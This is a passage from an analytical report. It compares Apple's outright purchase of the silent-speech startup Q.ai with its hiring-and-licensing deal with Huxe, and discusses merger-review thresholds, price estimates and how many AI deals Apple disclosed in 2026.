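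The strongest argument against tighter rules is that they could hurt employees. Microsoft told the CMA that hiring people from other companies is an important part of a free labor market, which is true even though Microsoft had an interest in saying so. An engineer who has to wait months for a regulator before starting a new job loses income and may lose the offer. A startup with little money left may not survive the wait. Investors may also be less willing to fund new companies if it becomes harder to recover money from the ones that fail.

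Companies also need to know in advance whether a review is possible. Illumina lost billions on a purchase that the Commission turned out to have no power to review. Clear thresholds prevent such surprises, but they also let through harmful deals that fall just below them. Call-in powers let regulators review more of those deals but make the outcome less predictable for other companies.

There is a good case for closer review when a large company pays hundreds of millions of dollars for the team of an active competitor. The authorities could require companies to report such deals whenever the combined cost of the license, the waiver and the pay packages exceeds the ordinary merger-reporting threshold. This would remove the advantage of hiring and licensing over an acquisition without affecting ordinary recruitment. Companies could still dispute how much of an engineer's pay is normal salary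 and how much is part of the price of the deal.

Neither that rule nor the changes under discussion in Germany would have applied to Huxe. LexBlog reports that Mundt suggested lowering the value threshold from €400 million to €300 million and counting a startup's possible future activities in the country. Counting future activities might have brought in Inflection, which had plans but few German users. Huxe would have fallen far short of even the lower threshold, and it had given up its plans.

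A threshold low enough to cover Huxe would also cover many harmless deals. The more realistic concern is that one large company might absorb dozens of small teams in the same field. The Merger Regulation combines deals made within two years only if they are between the same parties, so Apple's agreements with Huxe, Animato and Ascend.io would each count separately. Even adding up the startups' sales would make little difference if most of them had hardly any. An authority concerned about such a series of deals would have to look at what the teams were working on, which the Commission can already do with the Article 14 reports.

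## How does the Huxe deal compare with Apple's purchase of Q.ai?

Apple bought the Israeli startup Q.ai outright a little over four months before it reported the Huxe deal. Press estimates of the price run from $1.5 billion to nearly $2 billion, and about 100 employees were to move to Apple. Apple now owns Q.ai's technology, while Huxe still owns its own and can license it to Apple's competitors. Apple confirmed the Q.ai purchase on January 29, 2026, the day the news broke, but has made no comparable announcement about Huxe.

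### What Q.ai was working on

News stories call both companies AI audio startups, but they worked on different problems. Huxe generated speech for people to hear, while Q.ai aimed to make machines understand people who speak very quietly or without making a sound.

Apple said that Q.ai used machine learning to help devices understand whispers and to improve audio in difficult surroundings (Nellis, 2026, *Apple acquires Israeli audio AI startup Q.ai*, Reuters). In 2025, Q.ai applied for a patent on detecting words from tiny movements of facial skin. Silently mouthing a word still moves the face, so a sensor close to it could give software enough information to work out the word. The application also covers identifying the person and estimating their emotions, heart rate and breathing rate.

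Music Business Worldwide's *Apple acquires AI audio startup Q.ai said to be worth nearly $2bn* cites a Financial Times report that Q.ai's patent filings show the technology being used in headphones or glasses. Someone wearing them on a crowded train could ask Siri a question without anyone else hearing it. Patent filings are better evidence of what a company hopes to protect than of how well its technology works, and Apple did not tell Reuters what it would do with the technology.

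Aviad Maizels, Yonatan Wexler and Avi Barliya founded Q.ai in 2022 and ran it largely in secret. Its legal name is Q (Cue) Ltd., according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple acquires AI startup Q.ai for reported $2B* (2026). GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet, was one of its first investors. GV's *Making Technology Disappear* describes Wexler as a prize-winning machine learning researcher and Barliya as an engineer who had worked on self-driving systems and a lunar spacecraft. About 30% of the staff were drafted into military service after the October 7, 2023 attack on Israel.

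Maizels, Q.ai's chief executive, had sold a company to Apple before. In 2013 Apple bought PrimeSense, which developed the technology behind Kinect, Microsoft's motion-sensing camera for the Xbox. 9to5Mac's *Apple acquires secretive Q․ai startup for $2 billion* puts the price at $345 million. PrimeSense's work later became the basis of Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone by recognizing its owner's face. Apple introduced Face ID in 2017, four years after the purchase, so Q.ai's work could also take years to reach a product.

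### How much did Apple pay for Q.ai?

Apple did not disclose a price, and reporters have published three estimates. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the terms, put the value at "close to $2bn", as quoted by Music Business Worldwide. Nellis reports about $1.6 billion, citing a single source. CTech's *We sped research that should have taken 20 years*, from the Israeli business press, gives an unattributed estimate of $1.5 billion.

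These figures may not include the same payments. A buyer often sets aside shares for the employees it wants to keep, or promises more money if the team meets certain targets. If the Financial Times's sources counted such payments and Reuters' source did not, both reports could be right. This explanation is only a guess, and the evidence only narrows the price to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion.

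The highest figure has been repeated most widely, and later reports have dropped its qualifications. Two weeks after the announcement, 9to5Mac's *Kuzu database company joins Apple’s list of recent acquisitions* (2026) said Apple had confirmed a "$2 billion acquisition", although Apple had confirmed only the acquisition, not the price. Bergmann writes that Apple paid around $2 billion and does not mention the lower estimates. Neither article offers new evidence for the number.

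Apple's accounts don't settle how much it paid for Q.ai. Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the period that includes the purchase, has no separate line for acquisitions in its cash flow statement. The "Other" line under investing shows net spending of $1.584 billion over six months, almost exactly Reuters' figure. But Apple spent $635 million under the same heading in the same months a year earlier. If its ordinary spending there was similar this time, only about $950 million would be left for Q.ai, well below every estimate. Apple may also have paid partly in shares or agreed to pay part of the price later.

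Even at $2 billion, the purchase would have cost Apple only about six days' profit, as it made a net profit of $29.6 billion in that quarter.

Q.ai is Apple's second-largest acquisition at any of the three price estimates. The largest is Beats, the headphone maker Apple bought for $3 billion in 2014. Before Q.ai, the second-largest known purchase was Intel's smartphone modem business, which cost $1 billion in 2019, according to MacRumors' *Apple Made Its Second-Biggest Acquisition Ever This Year* (2026). Adjusting for inflation would raise the Intel price to roughly $1.3 billion, which is still too low to change the order.

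GV also calls Q.ai Apple's second-largest acquisition. As a shareholder in Q.ai, GV should have a good idea of what Apple paid, though it can't know the undisclosed prices of Apple's other acquisitions. Still, Apple would have found it hard to hide another purchase of this size.

### The two deals side by side

| | Q.ai | Huxe |
|---|---|---|
| What Apple obtained | The company | A right to offer jobs to certain employees, and a non-exclusive license |
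| Who moved | About 100 employees were to join, including the three founders | No confirmed moves |
| Who owns the technology afterward | Apple, through Q.ai | Huxe |
| Whether competitors could license it | Only if Apple agreed | Yes, from Huxe |
| How the news came out | Apple confirmed it on January 29, 2026 | The European Commission published Apple's report in October 2026 |
| Price | Not disclosed; estimates of $1.5 billion to nearly $2 billion | Not disclosed; no estimates |

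The first row assumes that Apple bought Q.ai's shares. Reporters and investors say only that Apple "acquired" Q.ai, without giving the legal form. A share purchase is most likely, since everyone involved describes the sale of a whole company and Q.ai's entire staff was to move.

Neither startup had a product the public could use when its deal became known. Q.ai had apparently never released one, and Huxe had closed its app. Apple was therefore paying for what each startup's staff knew and had already built, not for customers.

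The difference in ownership makes sense given what each company had developed. Other makers of headphones or smart glasses would presumably like to offer silent speech too, and owning Q.ai's technology lets Apple keep it from them. Apple had less to gain from exclusive use of Huxe's code, because Spotify had already built its own AI podcast feature without it.

9to5Mac calls Apple's confirmation of the Q.ai purchase "exceedingly rare" and notes that Apple generally says only that it buys smaller technology companies from time to time. It attributes the exception to the size of the deal, which is probably right, but Apple also had little choice by then. The Financial Times had the story, 100 employees and several venture capital firms knew about the sale, and Q.ai's investors were soon writing about it in public. Far fewer people had anything to announce in the Huxe deal.

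The two deals are also weak evidence against the idea that Apple hires staff and licenses technology to avoid merger review. If that were the aim, Apple should have made such a deal with Q.ai, whose lowest estimated price is about eleven times the basic US threshold for notifying a merger. (US rules exempt some purchases of foreign companies, so Apple may not have had to notify this one.) Instead, it bought Q.ai outright and used a hiring and licensing deal for Huxe, which was almost certainly too small to need approval anyway.

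Apple almost certainly paid much less to Huxe than it did for Q.ai, since a closed startup that had raised $4.6 million had no obvious way to command hundreds of millions of dollars, but nobody outside the deal can say how much less. Even a published license fee could not be compared directly with the price of Q.ai, because it would leave out whatever Apple offered the staff.

### How reporters drew the contrast

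Bergmann makes the comparison most directly. He writes that Apple has been buying expertise for months, while people who doubt its AI strategy point to the delays of its Apple Intelligence features and its dependence on Google. Some of these purchases cost billions, such as Q.ai, and others were made quietly, such as Kuzu, a Canadian database company. He presents Huxe as a third kind of deal, in which Apple gets the people but not the company.

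The amount of attention an Apple deal gets doesn't show how much Apple bought. Apple's purchase of Kuzu was as complete as its purchase of Q.ai. BetaKit's *Apple strikes deal to acquire Canadian database software startup Kuzu* reports that Apple agreed in October 2025 to buy all of Kuzu's shares and hire select employees. Yet the Kuzu purchase was as quiet as the Huxe hiring and licensing deal, and the public learned of both from the Commission's list.

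The third variety was not new either. In January, Apple had reported a deal with Animato on very similar terms. Mendes's *Apple strikes talent and IP deal with virtual avatar startup Animato* compares that deal with several earlier ones, including one with WhyLabs, which 9to5Mac's list dates to January 2025. Apple was therefore making deals of roughly this kind a year before it bought Q.ai.

The Kuzu deal is also easy to mistake for a 2026 deal, because the news came out in February of that year. BetaKit dates the agreement to October 9, 2025, and 9to5Mac lists the deal under October 10, the day Kuzu's public code repository became read-only. A group that included Semih Salihoğlu, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, founded the company in 2023. It developed a graph database, which stores the connections between records as well as the records themselves, and which a programmer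 can build into an app.

9to5Mac wrongly says that Kuzu was "large enough" for the EU to list it. Gatekeepers have to report deals of any size, so Kuzu's listing isn't evidence of a high price.

### Was Huxe the fourth AI deal of 2026?

The count by Mendes of Huxe as at least the fourth AI-related deal that Apple disclosed in 2026 holds up. At least six deals could belong to it:

| Company | Connection with AI | When Apple made or reported the deal | When it became public |
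|---|---|---|---|
| Q.ai | Understanding whispered and silent speech | By January 29, 2026 | January 29, 2026 |
| Kuzu | Doubtful: a graph database | October 2025 | February 2026 |
| invrs.io | AI-guided design of optical devices | October 2025 | February 2026 |
| Prompt AI | Recognizing people and pets in video | Around October 2025 | In the press, October 2025; on the Commission's list, by May 2026 |
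| Animato | AI avatars | January 2026 | May 2026 |
| Huxe | AI-generated audio | June 2026 | October 2026 |

Kuzu is the hardest to classify. Developers use graph databases to look up facts for AI models, but also for many other things. The other five clearly involve AI.

Prompt AI raises a different problem because its deal became public twice. iClarified's *Apple Snaps Up Prompt AI to Strengthen Smart Home and AI Teams* (2025) relayed the news from CNBC in October 2025. The company was missing from the list of Apple's 2025 deals that 9to5Mac took from the Commission's page on February 11, 2026, but by May 19 Mendes listed it among the deals Apple had disclosed. The Commission therefore probably published the entry between those dates. The count is four, with Huxe as the fourth, if both Kuzu and Prompt AI are left out, and six if both are included. Both totals are consistent with "at least"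 four.

The total depends on which companies a reporter counts as AI companies. MacRumors also covered Apple deals that became public between May and August, with the makers of a color grading tool, an app design tool, plasma simulations, and software for monitoring computer systems. None of these companies focuses mainly on AI, although some of their products may well use it.

Counting by deal date gives a different result. Kuzu, invrs.io and apparently Prompt AI belong to October 2025, which leaves only Q.ai, Animato and Huxe for 2026. Even that may be too many. Road to VR's *Apple Acquires Key Talent & Patents Behind AI Avatar Company ‘Animato’* dates Apple's report on Animato to January 19, so Apple and Animato could have signed in December. Apple and Q.ai could also have signed some time before they announced the sale.

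### Is Apple changing its approach?

Apple used several types of deal in both 2025 and 2026, and it bought some small companies whole. This pattern does not fit a shift from buying AI companies to hiring their staff between the Q.ai purchase in January 2026 and the Huxe deal in June. In 2025 Apple bought all the shares of Kuzu and IC Mask Design, a chip layout company, but only some of the assets of Pointable, an AI company. In 2026 it bought all of Q.ai and PlasmaSolve, a plasma simulation company, and took non-exclusive licenses from Animato and Huxe.

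Boyce reports that the Commission sees gatekeepers hiring startups' staff in this way. That observation covers several companies, so it doesn't show whether Apple is doing this more, less or about the same. To find out, someone would have to sort all of Apple's deals over several years by legal form and by the date Apple reported them.

They would also have to allow for deals that are made public late. 9to5Mac's list of seven Apple deals for 2025 was out of date within two weeks, when the Commission published the invrs.io deal.
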